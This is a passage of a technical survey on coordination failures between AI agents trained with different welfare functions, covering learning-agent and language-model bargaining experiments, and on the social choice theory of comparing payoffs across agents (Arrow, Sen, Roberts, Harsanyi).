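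LOLA agents lost half of their joint payoff in cross-play even though no one had given them a welfare function. Their policies react only to the previous pair of actions, and each training run settled on always playing Bach, always playing Stravinsky, or taking turns. Agents from runs that settled on different patterns then fail to coordinate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every run settled on mutual cooperation, so agents from different runs were compatible. Stastny and colleagues expect unmodified LOLA to fail in the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky game too.

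In the asymmetric Coin Game, amTFT agents sometimes mistook disagreement for defection. When a partner took a disagreement coin because its own fair policy allowed it, the agent treated the gain as undeserved and punished the partner.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the main contrast suggests. LOLA almost always learned an egalitarian division in the asymmetric Coin Game. The researchers labelled the runs slightly nearer the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian", so it is unsurprising that they found little extra failure between the two groups. They also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins, and runs in which amTFT agents trained on the sum ended up at the Stravinsky concert. The Stravinsky runs suggest that two developers could agree on a function and still release agents that clash.

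### Agents that accept several functions

A developer can instead give its agent a set W of acceptable welfare functions. Stastny and colleagues call this version amTFT(W). The agent starts with one function from the set. If its partner's behaviour fits another acceptable function, the agent treats this as disagreement and redraws at random from its set. It punishes only behaviour that looks like defection. Checking for disagreement first prevents the mistaken punishments.

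If two agents with the same two functions both switched whenever they disagreed, they would swap concerts forever. With random draws, they have a 50% chance of agreeing at each attempt, so on average they miss each other for only one stretch before settling.

In the experiments, coordination failed only when the two sets had no function in common. Agreement can still be slow when the sets overlap. If each agent accepts ten functions that all recommend different behaviour, and the agents share only one, each pair of draws succeeds with probability 1/100. Stastny and colleagues suggest that agents with large sets should favour the functions their partner is most likely to use.

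The table shows the normalised scores in the asymmetric Coin Game.

| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts the sum | Player 2 accepts the penalised sum | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **The penalised sum** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Flexibility helps a pair that would otherwise score 0.12, and only one player needs to be flexible. Different functions do not always conflict, since the pair with the functions reversed scores 0.92 in the table. A plausible explanation is that the players' demands are incompatible in the first case and compatible in the second. If the advantaged player insists on the sum, it punishes the disadvantaged player for taking what the penalised sum allows. With the functions reversed, the advantaged player is willing to give up more than its partner claims. Such generosity does not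 help in the Bach or Stravinsky game, where two excessively generous agents fail to coordinate, just as two demanding ones do.

### The cost of flexibility

An agent that accepts several welfare functions ends up with whichever of them its partner insists on. The March 2021 draft by Stastny and colleagues shows this with a protocol for the asymmetric game. The agents announce the functions they accept and draw one at random from those they share. If they share none, they fall back on a default policy.

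| Agent 1 accepts | Agent 2 accepts the sum | Agent 2 accepts the penalised sum | Agent 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The sum** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **The penalised sum** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Either** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents are flexible, they get (3, 1.5) on average, which is the Nash solution. But if the other stays flexible, agent 1 can raise its payoff to 4 by accepting only the sum, and agent 2 can raise its payoff to 2 by accepting only the penalised sum. If both insist in this way, they get nothing, so the agents are playing a game of chicken. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent insists with probability 1/3, both insist one time in nine, and their expected payoffs are about (2.67, 1.33). The developers therefore still have a bargaining problem, but it is now about which set of welfare functions each agent should accept instead of which concert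 to choose.

Stastny and colleagues write that an agent brings about a weak Pareto improvement when it adds welfare functions to the set it accepts. This holds if its partner is stubborn, but not if its partner is flexible. If agent 2 already accepts either function, agent 1 loses a unit of payoff by becoming flexible too.

When the agents in a game have the same interests, an agent loses nothing by being flexible. For example, if both get 1 for matching on either of two actions, accepting both actions is never worse than insisting on one. Flexibility can be a problem when preferences conflict, as in an example from the economist Thomas Schelling that the draft retells. A buyer's agent with no authority to pay more than $16,000 for a house gets it at that price, unless the seller has already committed to accepting no less than $19,000.

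An appendix to the published paper derives a limit on what flexible agents can achieve without becoming exploitable. If each developer's joint plan is an equilibrium, agent 1 cannot get more against agent 2's policy than it would by playing the part that agent 2's plan assigns to it. In the original mismatch, agent 1 therefore gets at most 2 and agent 2 at most 1, so neither agent does better by standing firm than by giving in completely. If agent 1's policy gave a stubborn agent 2 more than 1, agent 2 would have a reason to be stubborn, and agent 1's plan would no longer be an equilibrium.

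The stronger bound in the appendix, that each agent gets at most the lower of its payoffs under the two plans, does not follow. If the two over-generous agents each respond to a first-round mismatch by taking turns, beginning with Bach, both plans are still equilibria. With a discount factor of 0.96, the agents mismatch only once and average about (2.90, 1.43) including that round, well above the supposed limit of (2, 1). The limit does hold for agents that each claim their own favourite.

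*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) examines how to reach such a fallback when agents can read each other's code. Under certain assumptions about their beliefs, each agent prefers to be willing to renegotiate a failed deal at least to the point where each gets its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In this game that point is (2, 1), which the agents could reach by taking turns in two thirds of the rounds and staying apart in the rest. Staying apart gives up some payoff, but it removes the temptation to insist, because agent 2 then gets no more from the fallback than the 1 it gets from the Bach concert.

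Agents can also learn from experience which welfare function to use. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lets an agent choose among its own reward, the smaller of the two agents' rewards, and the negative of the gap between them. The agent optimises the chosen function, assuming its partner will respond selfishly, then checks its own reward. Over many episodes, it comes to favour the functions that earned it the most. No single function worked in all the games tested. In chicken, agents that maximised their own reward both went straight and got −100 each. Maximising the smaller reward avoided the crash, but failed in Bach or Stravinsky because it scores the two concerts equally and so gives the agents no way to choose between them.

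In another of their games, different functions were compatible. Two agents got (0, 0) whether both used the smaller reward, both used the gap between rewards, or they used one of each. Two selfish agents got −30 each, and an agent did better by dropping selfishness whatever its partner did. In chicken, the learned choice depended on the partner. The agent learned to use the two fairness measures against a copy of itself, but to be selfish against a simple learner that always adapts. The method therefore avoids crashes between equals but exploits a partner that yields, as expected when an agent picks its fairness norm by the reward it gets.

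The developers could avoid the problem by agreeing on a welfare function in advance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) recommends norms that agents can recognise and enforce. Agreeing on a function is easy in a two-by-two game, but the 2021 draft warns that developers of complex systems may be unable to coordinate on every detail that affects which equilibrium their agents reach.

### Language models that bargain

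The difference between social dilemmas and bargaining problems seems to hold for language models too. It is less clear whether rival welfare functions cause the same collapse, because the closest experiments either give only one side a fairness norm or let the agents disagree without losing anything.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired different models in matrix games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, models with at least 32 billion parameters kept cooperating with one another, while every pairing of different models that included an 8-billion-parameter model collapsed into mutual defection. Asking the models to reason step by step weakened both effects. This resembles the cross-play result for social dilemmas, except that here cooperation broke down because a partner defected.

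Agents had more trouble in bargaining games. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that communication consistently helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the battle of the sexes, Llama 4 Maverick's coordination improved modestly over the rounds when agents could not communicate and declined slightly when they could. In the repeated battle of the sexes in *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 agents came close to perfect coordination by the end, while pairs of Llama 3.1 405B agents remained largely uncoordinated. Each pair consisted of two copies of the same model, so agents can fail to coordinate even when their training is identical.

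Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, varied the agents' attitudes to fairness directly. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, bargained over road space on behalf of self-driving and human-driven cars. In each of up to five rounds, both announced the share they wanted, and they reached a deal if the shares totalled no more than the whole road. If they never agreed, the road was split in proportion to the number of vehicles, with a discount for the delay. The researchers ran 1,080 trials, half of them with background knowledge about traffic and safety. The table covers the trials with this knowledge.

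| Instructions | Trials ending in agreement |
|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 32% |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair | 55% |
| Only the self-driving cars' agent fair | 84% |
| Both fair | 99% |

Fair agents agreed almost every time, but more than a quarter of their trials were inefficient because they left too much of the road unclaimed. When the aggressive agents did agree, 98 percent of their deals were efficient.

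These trials set fairness against selfishness, but one result comes close to normative disagreement. When only the human drivers' agent was told to be fair, removing the traffic knowledge raised agreement from 55 to 70 percent. With the knowledge, that agent justified claiming more space by citing slow human reactions and the need for larger safety gaps. It could regard its larger claim as fair because it had adopted a different idea of what fairness required. The agents also lost less by disagreeing than in Bach or Stravinsky, since they still got about two thirds of the value of a proportional split.

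Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, simulated 600 debates in which two agents discussed how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators and other resources among eight patients. One agent received documents setting out an ethical framework such as utilitarianism or Rawlsian justice. The other had either no framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. After three rounds, each agent submitted its own allocation.

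The agents' final allocations often differed widely. When a Rawlsian agent debated a biased one, the worst-off patient had 59 percent of their needs met under the Rawlsian agent's final allocation and 6 percent under the biased agent's. Chaki and colleagues describe fairness as emerging from the joint result of a debate, but they report scores for two separate allocations, and nothing in the set-up forces the agents to agree on one. A hospital would have to choose a single allocation, and if it carried out a plan only when both agents endorsed it, many of these debates would presumably end like the mismatched concerts.

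Giving a model a welfare function also did not make the model maximise it. Utilitarian agents scored 5.17 on the utilitarian measure, while prioritarian agents, which were told to give priority to disadvantaged patients, scored 5.54. Rawlsian agents likewise did worse than prioritarian agents on the Rawlsian measure. The welfare functions that developers give their agents may therefore be a poor guide to whether the agents will clash.

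A model's default norm can also shift with its task. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models dividing resources for others tend to maximise total welfare unless told to be fair. Negotiating models sometimes default to equal shares instead. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both sides asked for the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5 percent of rounds, although their projects had different needs, and about half of those rounds ended inefficiently. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports that the criterion a model applies depends mainly on what it is asked to decide, such as whether a share is acceptable or whether to trade. Two copies of one model could therefore disagree about fairness if their developers framed the task differently.

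The disadvantage of being flexible probably carries over too. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that language models made concessions and accepted most offers. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-oss-120B had to agree with recorded human players, without talking, on who should get each of several disks. Both players lost a fifth of a disk's value if they disagreed. The model did about as well as a cooperative player. Such accommodating agents avoid most deadlocks, but a developer who knows that other agents will give way has good reason to release one that does not.

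## What must be comparable between agents for each function to make sense

Two developers can both train their agents on the sum of payoffs and still disagree about which outcome is best, because the sum depends on the units of each payoff. Observing the agents' choices cannot resolve the disagreement, because multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by 3, or adding 1 to each of them, changes none of its choices, even between gambles.

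In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, the payoffs are (4, 1) at the Bach concert and (2, 2) at the Stravinsky concert. Multiplying agent 2's payoffs by k turns these into (4, k) and (2, 2k). If a shared coin picks Bach with probability p, the expected payoffs are

V_1 = 2 + 2p,

V_2 = k(2 − p).

Agent 2 has the same preferences whatever k is. But the sum of the payoffs is 2 + 2k + (2 − k)p, which is highest at Bach if k is below 2 and at Stravinsky if k is above 2. For k between 1 and 4, the smaller payoff is largest when the two payoffs are equal, at p = (2k − 2)/(2 + k). The Nash product with a disagreement point of (0, 0) is k(2 + 2p)(2 − p). Because k multiplies the whole product, the best p is always 1/2.

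| k | Probability of Bach under the sum | Under maximin | Under Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | any | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

As agent 2's numbers grow, the sum favours it more because its gains look larger, but maximin favours it less because it looks better off.

Adding a constant to one agent's payoffs has different effects. In a game that never ends, with γ = 0.99, raising agent 2's reward by 0.01 at every step adds 1 to its value under every policy. If agent 2's payoffs rise by 1 in the concert game with k = 1, the sum still selects Bach every time, but maximin's probability of Bach rises from 0 to 1/3. The Nash probability of Bach rises from 1/2 to 1 if the disagreement point stays at zero. It stays at 1/2 if agent 2's disagreement payoff also rises by 1.

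### Comparability as invariance

Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves which of two days was warmer and which of two rises in temperature was larger, but not the ratio of two temperatures, so "twice as warm" has no meaning on these scales.

Economists treat payoffs in the same way. They specify which changes of scale leave the information in the payoffs intact, and they require a welfare function to rank outcomes identically before and after every such change. If the functions f_1, …, f_n are a permitted change, then

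W(V_1, …, V_n) ≥ W(V′_1, …, V′_n) exactly when W(f_1(V_1), …, f_n(V_n)) ≥ W(f_1(V′_1), …, f_n(V′_n)).

Permitting more changes reduces the information a ranking can use, so fewer functions pass the test. Sen introduced this approach in 1970, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) and Kevin Roberts (1980) worked out most of the results. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) restated them for engineers, and Hall and colleagues gave a more careful version in 2026. The table gives the main classes for functions that satisfy weak Pareto, anonymity and continuity.

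| What is comparable between agents | Permitted change to V_i | Admissible functions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a_i V_i + b_i | None, or the Nash product if the rule may use a benchmark |
| Levels | f(V_i), with the same increasing f for everyone | The payoff at one position, such as the lowest |
| Gains and losses | a V_i + b_i, with the same a for everyone | The sum |
| Levels, gains and losses | a V_i + b, with the same a and b for everyone | The average plus a term for inequality |

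### Arrow's theorem

Arrow studied the case with the least information, in which a rule uses only each individual's ordering of the outcomes. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, lists his four conditions:

- The rule gives a complete and consistent social ordering for every possible set of individual orderings.
- If everyone prefers x to y, then x ranks above y.
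- The social ranking of x and y depends only on how the individuals rank x and y. This condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always prevail.

With three or more outcomes, no rule satisfies all four. Majority voting fails the first. If three voters rank the outcomes x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

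Independence is the least obvious of the conditions. Hall and colleagues illustrate it with a rule that divides each agent's cost by the range of costs the agent could face and adds up the results. Suppose the outcomes x, y and z cost two agents (2, 4), (4, 2) and (3, 3). Both ranges are 2, so x and y tie at 3. If the costs of z change to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6, and x beats y with a score of 4/3 against 5/3, although the costs of x and y have not changed. An agent could exploit such a rule by misreporting its costs for an outcome that nobody will choose.

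Arrow left out both strength of preference and comparisons between people, and restoring only the first does not avoid his impossibility result. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, recalls a theorem to this effect from his 1970 book, and Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short proof. If an agent gets 1 from x and 2 from y, a change of scale can turn these payoffs into any other two numbers in the same order. For example, multiplying by 100 and subtracting 100 gives 0 and 100. The strength of the agent's preference between x and y is therefore meaningful only relative to a third outcome, and independence excludes third outcomes from the comparison.

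Suppose a rule for two agents depends only on their payoffs and ranks (4, 1) above (2, 2). Rescaling each agent's payoffs separately can turn this pair into any other pair in which agent 1 prefers the first outcome and agent 2 the second. The rule must therefore follow agent 1's preference whenever the two disagree, which makes agent 1 a dictator. If the rule ranks (2, 2) higher instead, agent 2 is the dictator. The two outcomes cannot tie, because (5, 1.5) would then also tie with (2, 2), since the agents' preferences have the same pattern. That would make (5, 1.5) tie with (4, 1), even though it is better for both agents.

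Anonymity then eliminates the dictatorships too, since it requires (4, 1) and (1, 4) to tie. Shilov and colleagues write that no rule exists in this class even without anonymity, but they overlook the dictatorships, which Hall and colleagues include.

### Comparing levels

Suppose the designer can tell which agent is worse off but not by how much. A grid operator, for example, might know which household a power cut hurts most but not be able to measure the harm. The designer can then rescale payoffs in any way that preserves their order, as long as the same rescaling applies to every agent. Replacing payoffs of 1, 2 and 4 with 1, 3 and 4 preserves their order, but it changes the outcomes (4, 1) and (2, 2) to (4, 1) and (3, 3). The first outcome had the higher sum, 5 to 4, but now the second does, 6 to 5. Ranking outcomes by their sum therefore requires information that the designer does not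 have.

With two agents, only the minimum and the maximum pass the test. For every s between 1 and 4, the numbers 1, s and 4 are in the same order, so the rule must rank (s, s) above (4, 1) for all such s or below it for all such s. (If they tied for all such s, (2, 2) would tie with (3, 3), which violates Pareto.) If (s, s) always ranks higher, then (4, 1) ranks below (1.001, 1.001). By Pareto it ranks above (0.999, 0.999), so it must be worth the same as (1, 1), and its minimum determines its rank. If (s, s) always ranks lower, (4, 1) is worth the same as (4, 4), and its maximum determines its rank.

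In larger groups, the rule can use any fixed position, such as the median. An equity condition then singles out the worst-off agent, a step that Roberts credits partly to Hammond (1976). For example, a transfer that turns (0, 5, 10) into (2, 3, 10) helps the worst-off agent and keeps everyone in the same order, but a rule based on the median would reject it because the median falls from 5 to 3. The equity condition must be strong enough to exclude such a rule. Blackorby and Bossert use a weaker version that excludes only the best-off position.

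Leximin also passes the test, but it is not continuous. Shilov and colleagues derive a single numerical welfare function from a weaker form of continuity that leximin satisfies. That derivation fails because no numerical function can represent the leximin order. Hall and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming full continuity, which excludes leximin.

Maximin needs more information once agents can randomize. In the concert game, its choice of p depends on k, so the designer can't determine p by comparing levels only at the two concerts. The designer also has to compare levels across gambles, which fixes the units. Suppose agent 2 with a payoff of 1 is as well off as agent 1 with a payoff of 3, and agent 2 with 2 is as well off as agent 1 with 6. If both agents' payoffs are expected utilities and also measure how well off they are, the conversion between the two scales must be a straight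 line, and these two points determine it. One unit for agent 2 then equals three for agent 1. But a designer who knows this can also compare gains and losses, and so can no longer defend maximin by arguing that only levels are comparable.

### Comparing gains and losses

In other cases the designer can compare agents' gains and losses but not their levels. For example, a road operator may know how much money an hour's delay costs each driver but not how rich each driver is. The permitted changes then multiply everyone's payoffs by the same number but may add a different constant to each agent's payoffs.

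If adding a separate constant to each agent's payoffs never changes the ranking, an anonymous rule for two agents that satisfies Pareto must rank outcomes by their sum. Suppose (4, 1) ranked above (2.5, 2.5), which has the same total. Subtracting 1.5 from agent 1's payoffs and adding 1.5 to agent 2's turns the pair into (2.5, 2.5) and (1, 4), so (2.5, 2.5) would rank above (1, 4). Then (4, 1) would rank above (1, 4), but anonymity requires them to tie. Assuming that (4, 1) ranks lower leads to the same contradiction, so outcomes with equal totals tie. Pareto ranks (2.5, 2.5) above (2, 2), so (4, 1) also ranks above (2, 2).

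Without anonymity, the agents can have different weights. Roberts attributes the general result to d'Aspremont and Gevers. The weights have to come from outside the theory, for example from legal entitlements or the number of people each agent represents.

Roberts shows that a designer comparing gains and losses needs to know more than which of two is larger. Suppose a move from y to x helps agent 1 and harms agents 2 and 3, and that agent 1's gain is larger than agent 2's loss, which is larger than agent 3's. If the changes are +4, −3 and −2, the total falls by 1. If they are +6, −3 and −2, it rises by 1. The changes have the same order of size in both cases, so that order does not determine which outcome has the larger sum.

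Roberts proves that if a rule may use only the order of gains and losses between the two outcomes it is ranking, it must either be a dictatorship or add the payoffs of two individuals and ignore everyone else. Other outcomes can provide the information needed to compare the combined loss of several agents with another agent's gain. Suppose moving from y to x benefits agent 1 and harms agents 2 and 3, and agent 2 prefers some outcome z to y by exactly as much as agent 3 prefers y to x. The combined loss of agents 2 and 3 then equals agent 2's loss in going from z to x, which the designer can compare with agent 1's gain. The usual theory avoids the difficulty by starting with numerical payoffs, but Roberts points out that these already contain information about other outcomes, which the independence condition might seem to exclude.

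### Comparing levels as well as gains and losses

If the designer can compare both, every permitted change applies the same scale factor and the same constant to everyone. Two machines that share a workload and measure their delays in minutes might qualify, if a minute matters equally for both and zero delay means the same thing. The admissible functions are

W = average payoff + g(V_1 − average, …, V_n − average),

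where doubling all the deviations from the average doubles g. The requirement on g follows from the permitted changes. Adding a constant to every payoff leaves the deviations alone, and doubling every payoff must not affect how the average trades off against inequality.

This allows less variety than it seems to. Roberts gives the example of a two-person society that is indifferent between (10, 10) and (8, 14). It must then also be indifferent between (10, 10) and both (9, 12) and (6, 18), which halve and double the distances from 10. A loss of one unit for the worse-off person always requires a gain of two for the other, however unequal the two already are. With two agents and anonymity, every function in the class has the form of the inequality penalty introduced earlier, the sum minus k times the gap, with k = 1/3 in Roberts's example.

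Alpha-fairness is not in this class except at its two ends, the sum and maximin. With α = 2, the score is −1/V_1 − 1/V_2, so (2, 2) scores −1 and ranks above (4, 1), which scores −1.25. Adding 10 to every payoff reverses the ranking, because (12, 12) scores −0.167 and (14, 11) scores −0.162. A designer who wants to penalise inequality more when everyone is poor therefore needs a meaningful zero, such as a payoff at which life is neither good nor bad. Given such a zero, the only permitted change is to multiply all payoffs by the same positive number, which doesn't affect how alpha-fairness ranks positive payoffs. Blackorby and Bossert describe another case, in which the unit has an absolute meaning but the zero does not. This leads to functions of the form −Σ e^(−cV_i), where a larger c means more concern for the worst-off.

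The choice narrows further if we require that agents who get the same payoff in both outcomes not affect the ranking. The generalised Gini function violates this condition in groups of three or more. Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem by Robert Deschamps and Gevers that, for such groups, this condition, anonymity, strong Pareto and the weak equity condition together force the rule either to be leximin or to follow the sum whenever the totals differ. This partly supports treating the utilitarian and Rawlsian views as the main alternatives, but the theorem excludes compromises between them only if we accept the condition about unaffected agents.

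### A benchmark in place of comparisons

Nash welfare passes the strictest test if independence is relaxed so that the ranking of x and y can also depend on the payoffs at one fixed benchmark outcome, such as the disagreement point. Measuring each agent's gain over the benchmark removes the constant b_i, so the permitted changes can only multiply each agent's gain by its own positive number.

The argument for the sum also works here, with multiplication in place of addition. Suppose (4, 1) ranked above (2, 2), with gains measured from (0, 0). Halving agent 1's gains and doubling agent 2's must preserve the ranking, so (2, 2) would rank above (1, 4). Then (4, 1) would rank above (1, 4), but anonymity requires those two to tie. The opposite assumption fails for the same reason, so (4, 1) and (2, 2) must tie, as they do under the Nash product. Without anonymity, each agent's gain can have its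 own exponent in the product.

Shilov and colleagues apply this to irrigation. A regulator cannot easily compare what water is worth to farmers who grow different crops on different land, but receiving no water is a natural benchmark. If farmer i gains q_i per unit of water and has water rights c_i, maximizing the weighted Nash product gives them a share c_i/(c_1 + … + c_n) of the water, whatever the values q_i are. If two farmers have equal rights but each unit is worth three times as much to the second, Nash welfare gives each farmer half the water. Maximizing the sum gives it all to the second farmer, while maximin gives three quarters to the first. Only the last two allocations require the regulator to know how the farmers' values per unit compare.

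This independence from scale is a disadvantage if the regulator does know how the agents' payoffs compare. If everyone agrees that agent 2's payoffs in the concert game should count ten times as much, Nash welfare still selects a fair coin.

The same physical system can fall into different comparability classes, depending on the planner's judgment. Shilov and colleagues discuss commuters who share a congested road. A planner could treat delays as fully comparable because everyone has 24 hours in a day. A planner who converts delays into money but ignores incomes can compare only gains and losses. If long-distance commuters accepted a longer journey for a larger house, a planner might decline to compare their delays with anyone else's and use the uncontrolled traffic pattern as a benchmark.

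The class of permitted changes also limits what one can conclude from the amount of welfare. If the agents' zeros are arbitrary, the ratio of two sums has no meaning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation has a total of 6 and mutual defection a total of 2, which gives a price of stability of 3. Adding 10 to each payoff lowers it to 26/22, or about 1.18, although the agents face the same choices. Ratios of differences don't change. With or without the extra 10, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the total by 4/3 as much as moving from mutual defection to exploitation. For the Nash product, ratios are meaningful because every permitted change multiplies all the products by the same number. Reporting a percentage improvement in total reward therefore assumes a meaningful zero as well as a common unit.

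### Whether comparisons are matters of fact

The theorems establish which comparisons each function needs, but not whether anyone can make them. Even Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had doubts. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes him on adding up different people's happiness: "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

The economist Lionel Robbins made the best-known case against comparing satisfaction between people. He was attacking the argument that an extra pound is worth less to the rich than to the poor, so that taking money from the rich and giving it to the poor raises total satisfaction. If two observers disagree about whether someone prefers one good to another, Robbins (1932) wrote, they can ask the person or watch what the person chooses. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets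 from £2,000, they have no such test, because A can't observe B's satisfaction and a blood test wouldn't measure it. Robbins imagined someone who insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower caste, a claim that others might find hateful but could not prove false.

Robbins concluded that interpersonal comparisons of utility are "essentially normative" and have no place in pure science, which is a weaker claim than saying nobody should make them. In a 1938 article quoted in Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, he called his own politics "provisional utilitarianism" and wanted economists to state openly that they were assuming equal capacities for satisfaction. In that 1938 article he also quoted the economist William Stanley Jevons's line "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", which Sen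 attributes to Robbins himself. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most economists came to accept that such comparisons were impossible.

Harsanyi argued that people make comparisons through empathy. To judge whether Ann would suffer more than Bob from losing a job, an observer imagines being Ann, with her tastes and circumstances, and then being Bob. The observer assumes that people react to the same things in much the same way, apart from the effects of known differences such as upbringing and health. Harsanyi defended this assumption as ordinary scientific practice, arguing that if two people behave alike in every observable way, there is no reason to claim a hidden difference between them.

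This is a good reply to the caste example because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the tenfold difference. It helps less when people visibly differ. If Ann reacts more strongly than Bob to every loss, she may feel more or merely express more, and we can't tell which from similarity.

Arrow used the term "extended sympathy" for judgements that it is better to be person A in situation x than person B in situation y. Such judgements compare levels, so they would support maximin on their own. But observers may disagree, and combining their judgements raises Arrow's problem again. *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Roberts, 1996) proves under mild conditions that if the observers can compare levels and differences but nothing more, the combined comparisons must be those of a single observer. If they can also compare ratios, the combination must be a product of powers,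 much like Nash welfare with the observers in place of the agents.

Sen gives two further replies to Robbins. The first, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, is that people could hardly understand other minds without comparing them with their own. The second is that comparisons need not be about feelings. Someone who has lived in poverty for years may learn to take pleasure in small things, so a measure based on pleasure or desire could understate how badly off that person is. Incomes, Rawls's primary goods, and what people are able to do and be are easier to observe. Using them makes the comparison more factual, but someone still has to decide that they are the right things to compare.

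### When the scale is only roughly known

In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) argued that people often make judgements that need only partial comparability, whereas both sides of this debate had tended to assume that comparisons are either exact or impossible. Sen later gave the example of the emperor Nero, whose pleasure at watching Rome burn was surely smaller than the combined suffering of the other Romans, even if nobody can put their feelings on an exact scale.

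Sen's method compares totals under every set of relative scales that the available information allows. One outcome ranks above another if its total is at least as high under every set and higher under at least one. In the concert game, Bach has the larger total whenever k is below 2, so a designer who is confident that k is between 0.5 and 1.5 can rank Bach first. If k could be anything from 1 to 3, the method does not rank the two concerts. With no information about k, the method ranks one outcome above another only if no agent is worse off and at least one is better off.

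An incomplete ranking is awkward for a learning algorithm, which has to choose some policy. Roberts suggests assigning probabilities to the possible scales and maximising the expected total, but the result can depend on whose payoffs serve as the unit. Suppose k is equally likely to be 1 or 4. In agent 1's units, Bach's total exceeds Stravinsky's by 2 − k, which averages −0.5, so Stravinsky ranks higher. In agent 2's units, the difference is 2/k − 1, which averages +0.25, so Bach ranks higher. Roberts also mentions ranking one outcome above another only if its total is very probably larger. This rule does not depend on the unit, but it leaves some pairs unranked, including this one.

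### Rewards that a designer wrote

Reading a software agent's reward function does not show how its units compare with another agent's, even though the function can be inspected in a way that a mind cannot. Suppose one team gives its delivery robot a reward of 10 for each parcel and another team gives its robot 1. The first robot does not necessarily gain more from a delivery, because its programmers could have written 1 and got the same behaviour. Harsanyi's assumption of similarity helps little unless the agents are copies of one program with the same reward function.

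If the rewards stand for the interests of the people the robots serve, comparing rewards means comparing those people's interests, and the arguments of Robbins, Harsanyi and Sen apply. If the rewards do not stand for anyone's interests, the designer has to choose their relative scale by deciding on priorities, which can be done well or badly, because there is no scale to discover.

Even when payoffs share a physical unit, someone must still judge how much that unit matters to each agent. In a simulation by Hall and colleagues, a server divides its transmitting power among three video streams, and each user's payoff is the number of frames per second they receive. The utilitarian controller gave the power to the users who could turn it into frames most efficiently and starved the others. The maximin controller aimed for equal frame rates, however inefficient that was, and the Nash controller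 divided the power equally. If one user is a surgeon watching an operation and another is watching a film, an extra frame matters more to the surgeon, so even a perfectly measured sum of frames would give the surgeon too little weight.

Designers also change rewards for technical reasons, often adding small bonuses to help an agent learn, such as a reward for getting closer to its goal. If each bonus equals the discounted rise in some measure of progress, the bonuses in a game that never ends add up to the same total under every policy from the same starting state. This total changes neither the agent's best policy nor the ranking of policies by the sum of the agents' values. But it does shift the agent's own value, so maximin may select a different policy, and so may Nash welfare with a fixed zero.

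A designer who cannot observe people's true payoffs has to rely on a proxy. Hall and colleagues work out when the proxy ranks outcomes as the true payoffs would. For the sum to do so over a wide enough range of outcomes, each agent's proxy must be its true payoff multiplied by a number common to all agents, plus any constant. For Nash welfare, it is enough that each agent's proxy gain over the benchmark is proportional to its true gain, and the ratio may differ between agents. Their example is a household that generates electricity, uses some of it and exports the rest. The grid operator does not know how much the household values the electricity it uses. But each exported unit brings the household a constant benefit, so if the benchmark is zero exports, measuring exports is enough for Nash welfare. To use the sum, the operator would also need to know how much each household values a unit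 of exports.

If developers report their own agents' payoffs, they can gain by misreporting them, but in a different way under each function. Under the sum, agent 2's developer in the concert game can triple the agent's reported payoffs, which moves the choice from Bach to Stravinsky and raises agent 2's true payoff from 1 to 2. Under maximin, agent 2 already gets Stravinsky every time, but agent 1's developer can halve that agent's reported payoffs. This makes agent 1 look worse off, which raises the probability of Bach from 0 to 1/2 and agent 1's true payoff from 2 to 3. Under Nash welfare, rescaling the payoffs doesn't affect the choice, but changing the benchmark does. If agent 2's developer claims that the agent would get 1 without an agreement, the product becomes (2 + 2p)(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0, so agent 2 gets Stravinsky every time.

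## Ways of putting agents' rewards on a common scale

A designer may have to choose a policy without knowing how much one agent's payoffs matter compared with another's. Designers usually either rescale each agent's payoffs by a fixed rule or use an objective that doesn't depend on the payoffs' units. Every such method needs outside information, such as a list of possible outcomes, a fallback or a physical measurement, and this information can change which policy is chosen.

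### Setting every range to one

Range normalisation gives each agent's worst outcome a score of 0 and its best a score of 1:

N_i = (V_i − worst_i) / (best_i − worst_i).

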